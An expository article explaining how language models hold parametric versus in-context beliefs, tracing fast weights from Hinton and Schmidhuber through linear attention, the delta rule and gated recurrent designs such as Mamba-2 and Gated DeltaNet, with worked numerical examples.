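# Fast weights, recurrent state and test-time training, and the line between in-context and parametric belief in language models

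## Weights, context and the two kinds of belief

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. When it answers a question, it can draw on information stored in its parameters during training and on the text it is currently processing, called the context. Researchers usually classify what a model knows, or seems to know, by which of these two sources it comes from.

Suppose a model finished training while Ruth Adler was chief executive of a company called Norvik, and many pages in its training data named her in that post. A user then pastes in a press release announcing that Paul Mensah has taken over, and asks who leads the company. If the model answers "Mensah", people usually say it has an in-context belief that Mensah leads Norvik, which has overridden a parametric belief that Adler does. In a new conversation without the press release, the model will most likely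 answer "Adler".

That description fits an ordinary model fairly well, but it is much less clear how to describe a model that changes some of its own weights while it reads the press release.

### From text to prediction

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the example of the German word *Trägheit*, which splits into three tokens. The model replaces each token with a vector, which is a list of numbers. In Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, each vector has 8,192 numbers, according to *Understanding Transformers and Attention Mechanisms* (Serret, 2026). The model then mostly multiplies vectors by matrices, grids of numbers that turn one vector into another. The numbers in these matrices are the model's weights. A model's parameters also include added constants called biases, but many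 writers use "weights" and "parameters" interchangeably. Finally, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The program picks one token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

Training sets the weights. The network receives a stretch of existing text, and the training program compares its prediction with the token that actually came next. The error, or loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the right token. For each weight, calculus gives the rate at which the loss would change if that weight changed a little, and the list of all these rates is the gradient. Gradient descent moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

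$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla_\theta L$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the weights, $L$ for the loss and $\eta$ for the step size. A single sentence about Adler usually changes the weights very little. But Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, was trained on more than 15 trillion tokens, and a network trained on that much text will give "Adler" a high probability after "the chief executive of Norvik is" if the fact recurs often enough. The sentence itself does not appear in the file of weights. Later rounds of training, which teach the model to follow instructions and to prefer some answers to others, adjust the weights further.

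The standard design for large language models is the transformer, a stack of similar blocks (80 in Llama 3 70B). Each block has two main parts, attention and a feed-forward layer (also called an MLP). Every token has its own running vector, and each part reads that vector, computes something from it and adds the result back (Jurafsky and Martin 2025, an earlier draft of *Speech and Language Processing*).

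Attention brings in information from other tokens. Three trained matrices turn the vector $x_t$ of token $t$ into a query $q_t = W_Q x_t$, a key $k_t = W_K x_t$ and a value $v_t = W_V x_t$. The key works like an address to store something under, the value like the content stored there, and the query like the address to look up. The model compares the query with the key of every token up to the present one, and averages the values according to how well the keys match:

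$$\alpha_{ti} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_i/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{j \le t} \exp(q_t \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}, \qquad o_t = \sum_{i \le t} \alpha_{ti}\, v_i$$

Dividing by $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the length of a key, keeps the scores in a moderate range. Softmax then turns the scores into shares that add up to one, and because it uses an exponential, the best match gets a disproportionately large share. If the last token of the question produced scores of 3 for "Mensah", 1 for "Norvik" and 0 for "announced", the shares would be about 84, 11 and 4 per cent, and the output would consist mostly of the value stored at "Mensah". Real models run many such lookups, called heads, side by side in every block. The literature calls the shares "attention weights", but they are not parameters, since the model computes them afresh for every token.

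The feed-forward layer multiplies a token's vector by one matrix, applies a simple function such as replacing negative numbers with zero, and multiplies by a second matrix:

$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = W_2\, f(W_1 x + b_1) + b_2$$

A transformer's feed-forward layer processes each token's vector separately, so the press release can affect the answer only through attention.

To produce the next token, the model needs the keys and values of all the earlier ones, but not their queries, since each query is used only when its own token is processed. Programs therefore discard the queries and store the keys and values in memory, in what is called the key-value cache. Without it, the model would recompute everything at every step, and Serret calculates that the total computation for a text of $N$ tokens would grow as $N^3$ rather than $N^2$. However, the cache takes up more memory with every token. By Serret's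 figures, Llama 3 70B has 80 layers and 8 key-value heads per layer, with 128 numbers in each vector, so each token adds 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 = 163,840 numbers to the cache. At two bytes per number, a document of 100,000 tokens takes up about 33 gigabytes.

After the model reads the press release, its weights are unchanged. The only addition is a set of keys and values, which the existing weight matrices computed from the text.

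### Why the weights stay and the context goes

Gradient descent in the middle of a conversation is mathematically possible, but there are practical reasons against it. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (Augenstein, 2025) notes that continual training is expensive and that methods that edit single facts in the weights can alter neighbouring facts or erase rare ones. One set of weights also commonly serves many users at once. If Norvik's press release, or a forged one, changed the weights for the person who pasted it in, it would change them for everyone else too.

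Language model systems discard the context because it is bulky to store as a cache, often private, and easy to supply again as text. Jurafsky and Martin use the term in-context learning for what a model picks up from a prompt with no change to its weights, and they note that when the conversation ends, "whatever was learned has vanished". A chat product can appear to remember a user across conversations by saving notes as text and adding them to the next prompt.

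The knowledge in fixed weights becomes outdated. According to *Tug-of-War within A Decade* (2026), this is why users often have to give a model recent facts in the context, and why those facts then conflict with what it learned in training.

### Parametric and in-context belief

Augenstein defines parametric knowledge as knowledge a model acquires in training and encodes in its weights. Contextual knowledge comes from the accompanying text, and a context-memory conflict arises when the two contradict each other. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) gives a simple example, in which a factual question follows the sentence "The capital of France is London." Whether a model follows the context or its parametric knowledge depends on the task, the model and the wording, so it has to be measured.

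Attributing a parametric belief to a model requires testing for it. Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, count a piece of knowledge as part of a model's belief only if the model gives the same answer to every rewording of the question and also rejects the rival answer. They require both because models tend to agree with whatever a user asserts, so a single "yes" is weak evidence. They treat the resulting set as a lower bound on what the model believes.

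The natural test for in-context belief is to compare the model's answers with and without the context. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) defines a belief shift as a change from $p(y \mid x, \varnothing)$, the probability of answer $y$ to question $x$ with no added context, to $p(y \mid x, c)$, the probability after context $c$. It applies the same test to a model's choice of actions. In ordinary usage, then, a parametric belief is one the model has from its trained weights, whatever the context, and an in-context belief is one it has because of what is in the context.

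The chief executive case shows a difficulty with the phrase "because of what the context says". In *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026) collected 8,746 handovers of posts such as chief executive and head of state and tested four open models on them. Sometimes a model had both names in its weights and gave the outdated one by default, but preferred the newer one once the prompt contained a cue such as "As of 2024". This was true of 4 to 10 per cent of the records where a model could produce the newer name at all, and in those cases a date at the front of the prompt brought out the newer name 61 to 81 per cent of the time. By the comparison test, the date has shifted the belief, because it changes the answer. But the date does not contain the name, so the context selected something that training had already stored.

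### Four differences under one name

When people contrast Adler in the weights with Mensah in the context, they have at least four differences in mind.

One difference is where the information is stored, with Adler in the weight matrices and Mensah in the cache. Researchers often link parametric knowledge to the feed-forward layers in particular, but Augenstein urges caution. In her group's experiments, removing most feed-forward neurons changed the predictions little, perhaps because attention matrices also store facts. The kind of information doesn't determine where it is stored either. Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026), in *Information Abundance Paradox*, treat weights and context as alternative places to hold the same information. They fine-tuned models on exam questions, each with eight documents attached, and varied how many documents came from the question's subject. Models trained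 with more relevant documents did better when helpful documents were present at test time, and worse when there were none. The researchers' explanation is that training is less likely to store an answer in the weights when the model can get it from the documents.

The two beliefs also differ in how the model acquired them. It learned of Adler through gradient descent, which made many small corrections across the whole network. A single forward pass over the press release was enough for Mensah, with no loss and no correction.

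The weights persist until someone trains the model again, while the cache normally lasts only as long as the conversation.

The two kinds of belief also differ in how widely they are shared. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) distinguishes a model, which is a particular set of weights, from an instance, which is the model together with a particular text in its context. Every instance inherits the belief about Adler, but only the instance with the press release has the belief about Mensah. Instances can also come to differ after starting from the same text. When Smolin and Wilder had a model reason about a case several times and then asked for a probability, roughly half of the variation in its answers for that case was associated with which stretch of reasoning it had produced.

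For most transformers in ordinary use, these four differences line up and a single word can cover them all, but they don't have to. An operator can put "Paul Mensah leads Norvik" into a system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes the user's input. The fact is then in the context without any gradient update, yet it lasts for as long as the operator keeps it, and all the product's users share it. Norvik could also fine-tune a private copy of the model on its own press releases. Gradient descent would then store the fact in lasting weights, but only Norvik's staff would use them. Neither case causes much confusion, because people go by location and call the first belief in-context and the second parametric.

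"Belief" here means a state that guides a model's answers and inferences. A model that has taken in Mensah's appointment should also give Mensah's name when someone asks who is likely to sign the company's next letter to shareholders. This definition keeps part of the ordinary notion of belief, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) describes as the attitude of taking something to be the case. The entry also reports the view that a stored representation counts as a belief only if it is ready for use in inference and planning. Whether language models have beliefs in any fuller sense is disputed, and so are the theories that would decide it. Smolin and Wilder asked models for 16 different judgements and decisions about each case, used some of the responses to infer a single number for the model's degree of belief, and predicted the rest from that number. For highly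 capable models, the predictions ordered pairs of cases correctly 80 to 95 per cent of the time. They concede that a sceptic could accept all this and still deny that the models believe anything. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) makes a weaker claim, that models' choices in simple decision problems are regular enough to predict, but that the factor a model names as most important only partly matches the one that seems to drive its choice.

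### When reading changes the weights

Telling the two kinds of belief apart by where they are stored works only if the weights stay fixed while the model reads, and in some designs they change. Some models write what they read into a matrix, and later tokens pass through that matrix much as they pass through a trained one. Others run gradient descent on some of their own layers while reading. Researchers call these rewritable numbers fast weights, and they call parameters that are set in training and fixed during use slow weights. There are also theorems that express the effect of a prompt in an ordinary transformer as a change of weights.

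When a model updates its layers as it reads, it is unclear whether a belief it forms from the text is in-context or parametric. If such a model reads the press release, gradient descent puts Mensah's name in the weights, as it once did with Adler's. But the name came from the context, it will normally disappear when the conversation does, and no other user's instance has it. The classification may matter in practice, because an answer alone does not show how a model will respond to later news about who runs Norvik. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) points out that a model can reach the same prediction by very different routes, and that the prediction leaves open how the belief behind it will respond to new evidence.

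## How linear attention and fast weights compute the same thing

The idea of weights that change while a network is in use is more than thirty years older than the transformer. It began as a theory of the brain. In *The Correlation Theory of Brain Function*, von der Malsburg (1981) proposed that connections between nerve cells change at two speeds. In his theory, slow changes, which he called plasticity, are the basis of long-term memory, and much faster changes are the basis of short-term memory. The fast changes switch a connection between conducting and not conducting, depending on how well the cells' signals agree.

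In *Using Fast Weights to Deblur Old Memories*, Hinton and Plaut (1987) gave every connection in an artificial network a slow weight and a fast weight, and the network used their sum. The fast weights learned more quickly but also decayed towards zero by 1 per cent after each update. Hinton and Plaut trained a small network on 100 random pairs of ten-digit binary strings until it knew them perfectly, and then on five new pairs, which damaged its memory of the old ones. When they retrained it on some of the old pairs, the old pairs they had left out improved as well, at first by nearly as much. This happened even when they retrained on only ten pairs. The fast weights had roughly cancelled the damage, and once they decayed, the network would go back to the newer pairs. Hinton and Plaut described the fast weights as an overlay that gives the network a "temporary context", so the word "context"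 was already used for a set of weights in 1987.

In that network, gradient descent changed both kinds of weight, at different rates. *Learning Temporary Variable Binding with Dynamic Links* (Schmidhuber, 1991) instead uses gradient descent to train only a slow network, which learns to change the weights of a fast network. The slow network reads each input and outputs the weight changes, and the fast network produces the answer.

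One experiment modeled a driver who parks in one of three slots, leaves for an unpredictable time and then has to find the car. The fast network had one input, which represented the question of where the car is, and one output for each slot, so it had three weights. The slow network received the slot's identity for one time step, along with random distracting signals, and had to set the three weights so that activating the input later would select the right slot. It learned to do this within 6,000 time steps. After training, the slow weights held a procedure for storing the car's current position in the fast weights.

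A slow network with one output for every fast weight soon becomes impractical, since a fast layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights. Schmidhuber's alternative was a slow network that outputs one number for each input and one for each output of the fast layer, 2,000 in all. Each weight changes by the product of the numbers for the input and output it connects. If $k$ is the list of numbers for the inputs and $v$ the list for the outputs, the change is the outer product $v k^\top$, a matrix whose entry in row $a$ and column $b$ is $v_a k_b$. In a simple task, spotting the first B after an A in a stream of events, the system needed 800 steps to learn with the product rule and 300 with one output per weight. Schmidhuber first called the changeable weights "dynamic links", then "fast weights" in *Learning To Control Fast-Weight Memories* (1992).

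### From a lookup to a matrix

Attention in a transformer looks like a different kind of mechanism, because it looks things up in a cache and changes no weights. The resemblance to fast weights appears once the softmax is gone, so that each value simply counts in proportion to the match $k_i \cdot q$ between its key and the query. The output is then

$$
\begin{aligned}
o &= \sum_i v_i\,(k_i \cdot q) \\
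  &= \sum_i v_i\,(k_i^\top q) \\
  &= \sum_i (v_i k_i^\top)\, q \\
  &= \Big(\sum_i v_i k_i^\top\Big)\, q \;=\; S q
\end{aligned}
$$

The second line only rewrites the dot product in matrix notation. The third moves the brackets, which is allowed because matrix multiplication is associative. In the last line, $q$ comes out of the sum because it is the same in every term. This leaves a matrix $S$ inside the brackets, which is the sum of the outer products of the values and their keys so far.

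Suppose a model has read two tokens, with keys $k_1 = (1, 0)$ and $k_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$ and values 1 and 2. For the query $(1, 0)$, the lookup in the first line gives 1 × 1 + 2 × 0.6 = 2.2. To use the last line, the model first computes $S = 1 \times (1, 0) + 2 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (2.2, 1.6)$, which has only one row because the values are single numbers. Multiplying $S$ by the query also gives 2.2. For the query $(0.6, 0.8)$, both methods give 2.6.

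The lookup needs the keys and values of all past tokens at the moment of the query. The matrix version needs only $S$, and a model can build $S$ as it reads, starting from zero and adding one outer product per token:

$$S_t = S_{t-1} + v_t k_t^\top$$

The model can then discard the token's key and value. In a head whose keys and values have 128 numbers each, as in Llama 3 70B, $S$ would have 128 × 128 = 16,384 numbers, however long the text. An ordinary cache adds 256 numbers per token for such a head, so it reaches the size of $S$ after 64 tokens and is more than 1,500 times that size after 100,000.

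In $Sq$, the matrix $S$ multiplies the query just as a trained matrix such as $W_Q$ multiplies a token's vector. This is Schmidhuber's arrangement, with the trained matrices $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ as the slow network and $S$ alone as the fast network. The slow network turns each token into a key and a value that change $S$. $S$ can also be called a recurrent state, meaning a fixed-size store that changes with each token and represents the past text. In *Fast weight programming and linear transformers*, Irie and Gershman (2025) point out that the matrix could be flattened into a long vector and the system described as a recurrent network with a linear update. Unlike the state of an older recurrent network, which is a vector multiplied by fixed matrices, $S$ is a matrix that multiplies later vectors.

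### What the softmax adds

Removing the softmax altogether makes attention worse in two ways. The match $k_i \cdot q$ can be negative, and the matches no longer add up to one, so the output is not an average of the values. Katharopoulos, Vyas and colleagues (2020), in *Transformers are RNNs*, kept the average and changed only the measure of similarity. They passed keys and queries through a function $\phi$, known as a feature map, and measured similarity by $\phi(k_i) \cdot \phi(q)$. Their $\phi$ replaces each number $x$ in the vector with $x + 1$ if $x$ is positive and with $e^x$ otherwise, which makes every similarity positive. The same regrouping then works, as long as the model also keeps a running sum of the keys for the denominator:

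$$
S_t = S_{t-1} + v_t\,\phi(k_t)^\top, \qquad
z_t = z_{t-1} + \phi(k_t), \qquad
o_t = \frac{S_t\,\phi(q_t)}{z_t \cdot \phi(q_t)}
$$

This is called linear attention because the work per token stays constant, so total computation grows in proportion to the length of the text. Katharopoulos and colleagues reported that it generated very long sequences up to 4,000 times as fast as ordinary attention.

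Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, showed that these equations match the ones from the early 1990s. The old system squashed the fast weights after each update and fed the raw input to the fast network. Removing the squashing and giving the fast network a separate query produces attention without the softmax. The linear transformer adds only the feature map and the division by $z_t \cdot \phi(q_t)$. Since the match is an algebraic identity, it holds for every input and every setting of the slow weights. Irie and Gershman add that later work found the division unnecessary in practice, and many recent models drop it.

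The result does not extend to ordinary attention, where the similarity is $\exp(q \cdot k)$, ignoring scaling. Turning that into a matrix would require a feature map for which $\phi(q) \cdot \phi(k)$ always equals $\exp(q \cdot k)$, and Katharopoulos and colleagues note that such a map needs infinitely many dimensions. The series $e^s = 1 + s + s^2/2 + s^3/6 + \dots$, with $s = q \cdot k$, shows why. Any single power needs only finitely many features. For vectors of two numbers, for example, $(q \cdot k)^2$ is the dot product of $(q_1^2, \sqrt{2}\,q_1 q_2, q_2^2)$ with the same expression in $k$, so three features are enough. But each higher power needs new features, and the series has infinitely many powers.

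No finite feature map can exactly reproduce the exponential similarity used in softmax attention. With $m$ features, a table of the similarities among any set of keys has at most $m$ linearly independent rows. With the exponential, all the rows are independent for any number of different keys, so a map with $m$ features cannot match it on $m + 1$ different keys. For any one query, some matrix gives the same output as softmax attention, but no matrix of fixed size does so for all queries and texts.

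Opinions differ on how well approximations of ordinary attention work. In a translation test by Schlag and colleagues, a method based on random features matched ordinary attention when it expanded each key from 64 numbers to 512. Irie and Gershman say that such approximations do not perform well in practical settings.

The exponential matters because it sharpens the lookup. In the earlier softmax example, with scores of 3, 1 and 0, doubling the scores would raise the largest share from 84 to 98 per cent. If the shares were proportional to the scores, the largest would be 75 per cent in both cases. Irie and Gershman conclude from the algebra that, without the softmax, an endlessly growing cache is no more powerful than a matrix of fixed size, because the two compute the same function. The extra memory is useful only if retrieval is sharp enough to pick out single items.

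### Writing only the difference

Adding outer products is a crude way to store facts. In the example above, the memory returned 2.2 for a key whose value was 1, and 2.6 for a key whose value was 2. The two keys overlap, since $k_1 \cdot k_2 = 0.6$, so each query also picks up part of the other key's value. Schlag and colleagues therefore replaced plain addition with an older rule from Widrow and Hoff (1960), the delta rule. Before writing, the model looks up what the memory already returns for the key, and then it writes only the difference:

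$$S_{\text{new}} = S + b\,(v - S k)\,k^\top$$

The number $b$ sets how much the new value replaces the old one. In Schlag and colleagues' model, it lies between 0 and 1, and the slow weights compute it for each token, so the model can learn during training how much each token should overwrite the memory.

The delta rule is a step of gradient descent. Take as the loss half the squared distance between the value and what the memory returns for the key, and work out its gradient with respect to $S$:

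$$
L(S) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert v - S k \rVert^2, \qquad
\nabla_S L = -(v - S k)\,k^\top, \qquad
S - b\,\nabla_S L = S + b\,(v - S k)\,k^\top
$$

So a model with this rule trains a small layer as it reads, with the key as the input, the value as the target and $b$ as the step size. Irie and Gershman show that plain addition is also a gradient step, but on the loss $-v \cdot (S k)$. That loss has no minimum and keeps falling as $Sk$ grows in the direction of $v$, so a model that stores the same pair twice retrieves twice the value.

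With $b = 1$ and an empty memory, the first pair gives $S = (1, 0)$ under either rule. For $k_2$ this memory returns 0.6, and the value should be 2, so the delta rule writes the difference of 1.4:

$$S = (1, 0) + 1.4 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (1.84, 1.12)$$

For $k_2$ the memory now returns 1.84 × 0.6 + 1.12 × 0.8 = 2, which is correct. For $k_1$ it returns 1.84, which is better than 2.2 but still wrong, because correcting the answer for $k_2$ changed the answer for $k_1$. If the model went over the two pairs repeatedly, as in ordinary training, $S$ would approach $(1, 1.75)$, which gives the right answer for both keys. A model that reads a text once can't make these repeated corrections.

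The rules differ most clearly when a fact changes. Suppose an empty memory receives $k_1$ first with the value 1 and later with the value 5. Addition stores both, so the memory returns 6, which the text never paired with that key. The delta rule subtracts the 1 that the memory already returns from the new value and adds only the difference, 4, so the memory then returns 5.

The second result is a revision of the kind that matters for belief. A long document might first describe Ruth Adler as Norvik's chief executive and later report that Paul Mensah has replaced her. If both passages produced the same key, an additive memory would return the sum of the vectors for the two names, and later layers would have to separate them. With the delta rule and $b = 1$, the memory would return Mensah's vector alone, provided the key has length one, as recent models of this kind usually ensure. Real passages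 will rarely produce identical keys, so the old name may fade only partly. The rule also revises only what is in $S$. The model's belief about Adler from training is in the slow weights, which reading does not change.

Schlag and colleagues tested whether small models could revise stored values. They gave the models sequences of 40 key-value pairs drawn from 20 keys, so that many keys received more than one value, and then asked for the latest value of one key. Models that used plain addition failed, and those that used the new rule outperformed every alternative tested.

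They then trained language models of about 40 million parameters on Wikipedia articles and measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between, so lower is better. Ordinary attention reached 34.1, linear attention with addition 38.3, and linear attention with the delta rule 35.5. When they let larger models carry the memory along without a reset, perplexity was above 260 with addition and 29.4 with the delta rule. Addition did worse partly because a matrix can hold only so many separate associations, and an additive memory can't remove old ones to make room. Many newer designs also let old content decay.

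### Trained layers as lookups

The regrouping works in the other direction too, and there it applies to the slow weights. Take any layer that multiplies its input $x$ by a matrix $W$. On training example $t$, one step of gradient descent changes $W$ by $e_t x_t^\top$, where $x_t$ is the layer's input on that example. The vector $e_t$ is the error signal, which is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output, multiplied by minus the step size. This is an outer product because each weight connects one input number to one output number, so its gradient is the product of a number from each end. After $T$ examples, the matrix is its initial value $W_0$ plus all these changes, and the layer computes

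$$W x = W_0\, x + \sum_{t=1}^{T} e_t\,(x_t \cdot x)$$

The sum is attention without the softmax. Its keys are the layer's training inputs, its values are the error signals, and its query is the current input. Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2022), in *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited*, call this the dual form of the layer. They credit the mathematics to Aizerman and colleagues, who published it in 1964 for the perceptron, an early neural network with a single output.

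In the Norvik example, every page naming Adler as chief executive added a term $e_t x_t^\top$ to each trained matrix it passed through. When a user asks who leads the company, each of those matrices combines error signals from all of training, weighting each by how well its input matches the current one. The formula is exact for plain gradient descent. Developers usually train language models with optimisers such as Adam, which rescale the step for each weight separately, so the individual changes are no longer outer products of an error and an input.

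The dual form is impractical for large models. A model trained on 15 trillion tokens would need about 15 trillion pairs of vectors for every matrix, while the ordinary form needs only the matrix. On a small scale, though, the dual form can show which training examples a prediction draws on. Irie and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers to recognise handwritten digits, and recorded all 384,000 inputs that each layer received during training. When the network classified a test image correctly, the digit whose training examples got the most total attention in the last layer was the right one about 85 per cent of the time.

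In a small recurrent language model trained on Wikipedia text, the training passages with the highest scores for a test sentence about a warship's role were about other warships and had a similar sentence structure. A sentence with the same structure about the singer Nina Simone was not among them. These scores leave out the error signals, so they show which examples a layer combines but not how the combination produces an answer.

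In another experiment, they trained the network on digits, where it reached 97 per cent accuracy, and then on pictures of clothing, after which its accuracy on digits fell to 45 per cent. In the dual form, every term from the first round of training is still in the sum, and masking the terms from the clothing pictures would restore the original accuracy. But the clothing terms also respond to digits. In one case the network took a clear "1" for a "3", and the strongest matches in its last layer were pictures of dresses, which happened to be class 3 in the clothing data. On this account, the apparent loss of knowledge is interference from later examples, much as the second pair in the delta-rule example spoiled the answer for the first.

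### One function, two kinds of access

A matrix built by reading and a matrix built by training have the same algebraic form, and either can be written as a lookup over the items that went into it. Linear attention gives the same output for every query whether the program stores a cache or a matrix, so a test that only compares a model's answers cannot show which one is in memory. If an in-context belief were defined as one the model looks up in a cache, and a parametric belief as one it gets by multiplying with a matrix, an engineer could change a belief from one kind to the other by rewriting the code, without changing the model or its answers.

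The two forms differ in what else one can do with them. An engineer can see from a cache which token contributed most to an output, but the matrix does not keep this information. The memory $(2.2, 1.6)$ came from the values 1 and 2 stored under two overlapping keys, but storing 2.2 under $(1, 0)$ and 1.6 under $(0, 1)$ would give the same memory. A cache can also be read later with a sharper similarity measure, such as the exponential, while storing the values in a matrix fixes the measure.

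The identity also does not establish how much a fast matrix and a trained one have in common beyond their form. Training adjusts a matrix to reduce the model's error in predicting text written by people, using error signals propagated back from the final output to each layer. The delta rule instead reduces the gap between the value the memory returns and the value the slow weights computed from the token. A model can therefore store a value perfectly and still predict poorly if its slow weights have not been trained to produce useful keys and values.

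Removing a source is harder in some forms of memory than in others. Suppose the press release about Mensah turns out to be a forgery. In a single layer with a cache, deleting the release's keys and values removes its influence completely. In an additive matrix, subtracting their outer products does the same, but only if someone kept the keys and values. With the delta rule, subtraction fails even then, because each write depended on what was in the memory at the time. In the earlier example, subtracting the first write from $(1.84, 1.12)$ leaves $(0.84, 1.12)$, which returns 1.4 for $k_2$, although the memory would have returned 2 if it had never stored the first pair. Trained weights have the same problem, since every error signal depended on all the training before it. In a model with many layers, deleting the release's cache entries is not enough, because the keys and values of later tokens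 already depend on the forged text. The reliable remedy is to run the model on the conversation again without the press release, which is possible only if someone has kept the text.

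## What a recurrent state keeps and loses, and how it can be read

A memory of fixed size has to lose something once a text is long enough. Linear attention with plain addition never clears anything, and the delta rule clears only what it finds under the key it is writing to. Most newer recurrent models also shrink the old state at every token:

$$\text{new state} = \text{forgetting factor} \times \text{old state} + \text{write}$$

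The forgetting factor, or gate, usually lies between 0 and 1, and in most current models the slow weights compute it for each token. A factor of 1 keeps everything and a factor of 0 empties the memory. Small losses compound over a long text, so at a factor of 0.99 per token, an item has 37 per cent of its strength left after 100 tokens and 0.004 per cent after 1,000.

### Gates

Mamba, which Gu and Dao introduced in 2023, is a state-space model, meaning that its state changes by a linear rule. Each layer has many channels, and each channel keeps a short list of numbers. Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester (2026), in *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models*, give the equations, which for a single number $h$ in the list come to

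$$h_t = e^{-\Delta_t a}\,h_{t-1} + \frac{1 - e^{-\Delta_t a}}{a}\,B_t\,x_t$$

Here $x_t$ is the channel's input and $a$ is a positive constant from training. The slow weights compute the step size $\Delta_t$ and the number $B_t$ from the token. The step size controls both forgetting and writing. With $a = 1$, a step size of 0.1 keeps 90 per cent of the old content and multiplies the new input by 0.1, while a step size of 3 keeps 5 per cent and multiplies the new input by 0.95. To produce its output, the channel multiplies each number in its list by another number, $C_t$, and adds the results. In fast-weight terms, the inputs $x_t$ of all the channels form the value, the numbers $B_t$ form the key, and the numbers $C_t$ form the query.

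Irie and Gershman point out that this is nearly the memory cell of the LSTM, a recurrent network from 1997. An LSTM's gates depend on the network's previous output, while Mamba's depend only on the current token and a few before it. This lets engineers train Mamba on all positions of a text in parallel, but it also means that a layer's gate cannot depend on what is in that layer's memory. A layer processing the text about Norvik can learn that "has stepped down" is usually a good point to forget something, but it cannot detect whether Ruth Adler's name is in its memory. Higher layers can partly make up for this, because their inputs already include what lower layers retrieved.

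Mamba-2 and many later designs give each head a matrix $S$, as linear attention does. With $v$, $k$ and the writing strength $b$ as in the delta rule, the main updates are:

| Model | Update | What the gate does |
|---|---|---|
| Mamba-2 (2024) | $S_t = \lambda_t S_{t-1} + v_t k_t^\top$ | One factor, $\lambda_t$, shrinks the head's whole matrix |
| Gated DeltaNet (2025) | $S_t = \lambda_t S_{t-1} + b_t\,(v_t - \lambda_t S_{t-1} k_t)\,k_t^\top$ | One factor shrinks the matrix, and the delta rule then replaces the value under the current key |
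| Kimi Delta Attention (2025) | $S_t = S_{t-1} D_t + b_t\,(v_t - S_{t-1} D_t k_t)\,k_t^\top$ | The diagonal matrix $D_t$ has a separate factor for each dimension of the key |
| RWKV-7 (2025) | $S_t = S_{t-1}\big(D_t - r_t (c_t \odot r_t)^\top\big) + v_t k_t^\top$ | As above, but the model erases under an address $r_t$ that can differ from the key it writes to |

In the last row, $\odot$ multiplies two vectors number by number, and $c_t$ sets how strongly to erase in each dimension. Kimi Delta Attention becomes Gated DeltaNet when all the factors in a head are equal, according to Frankenstein Transformer's software library documentation, *KDA Attention*.

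A small example shows how decay differs from the delta rule. Suppose a head has stored 1 under the key $(1, 0)$ and 3 under the key $(0, 1)$, so $S = (1, 3)$, and the text now gives the first key the value 5. Mamba-2 with a gate of 0.5 gets $(5.5, 1.5)$, which keeps half of the outdated value and halves the unrelated one. Gated DeltaNet with a gate of 1 and $b = 1$ gets $(5, 3)$, which is right for both. With a gate of 0.5 it gets $(5, 1.5)$. If the first item is the name of Norvik's chief executive and the second is its headquarters city, Mamba-2 cannot remove the old name, Adler, from this head without also erasing the city.

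Irie and Gershman show that the decay in Mamba-2 also follows from gradient descent. It comes from adding a penalty of $\tfrac{1}{2}(1-\lambda_t)\lVert S \rVert^2$ to the loss that plain addition minimises, the same technique as weight decay in ordinary training. Whether decay helps depends on the task. They report that Gated DeltaNet beats the ungated version at language modelling, but that forgetting made performance worse in some game environments.

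### A gated recurrence is masked attention

Mamba-2's rule has a second form, which comes from writing out the recurrence. Each write shrinks by every gate that comes after it, so

$$S_t = \sum_{i \le t} m_{ti}\, v_i k_i^\top, \qquad m_{ti} = \lambda_{i+1}\lambda_{i+2}\cdots\lambda_t$$

with $m_{tt} = 1$. Multiplying by the query gives the output:

$$o_t = S_t\, q_t = \sum_{i \le t} m_{ti}\,(k_i \cdot q_t)\,v_i$$

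This is attention without the softmax, with each match multiplied by a factor for how much of the item survives. If the rows of $Q$, $K$ and $V$ hold the queries, keys and values of all the tokens, the whole text takes one line, $O = (M \odot QK^\top)V$. For three tokens with $\lambda_2 = 0.5$ and $\lambda_3 = 0.8$, the matrix $M$ is

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.5 & 1 & 0 \\ 0.4 & 0.8 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

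The zeros stop a token from using later tokens. If every gate were 1, the other entries would all be 1, and the formula would be linear attention.

Dao and Gu proved this equivalence in 2024 and called it structured state-space duality. *Fast Weight Attention for Continual Learning* (Zhang, Ta and colleagues, 2026) describes how engineers use both forms in training. The masked form requires computation that grows with the square of the text's length, but a graphics chip can do it in parallel. The recurrent form requires far less computation but must process tokens one at a time. Training programs cut the text into chunks, use the masked form inside each chunk and pass a state from one chunk to the next. The equivalence holds for state-space models with a single forgetting factor per head. The original Mamba has a separate factor for every number in its state, so no single mask describes it.

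The factor $m_{ti}$ does not depend on the query, so a fact from the first page of a contract fades by the same amount whether or not the user later asks about it. In softmax attention, an early token's weight depends mainly on how well its key matches the query compared with other tokens' keys, though some position encodings also penalise distance.

### How much a matrix can hold

When a model with plain addition and keys of length one looks up the value it stored under $k_j$, it gets

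$$S k_j = v_j + \sum_{i \ne j} v_i\,(k_i \cdot k_j)$$

The sum is interference from the other items, and it is certain to vanish only when every other key is orthogonal to $k_j$. At most $d$ keys can be mutually orthogonal in $d$ dimensions, so a $d$-by-$d$ matrix can hold $d$ values exactly, and any further key must overlap with at least one of the others. A better writing rule does not raise this limit, because each row of the matrix has only $d$ numbers to adjust, while $d + 1$ arbitrary values impose $d + 1$ conditions on it.

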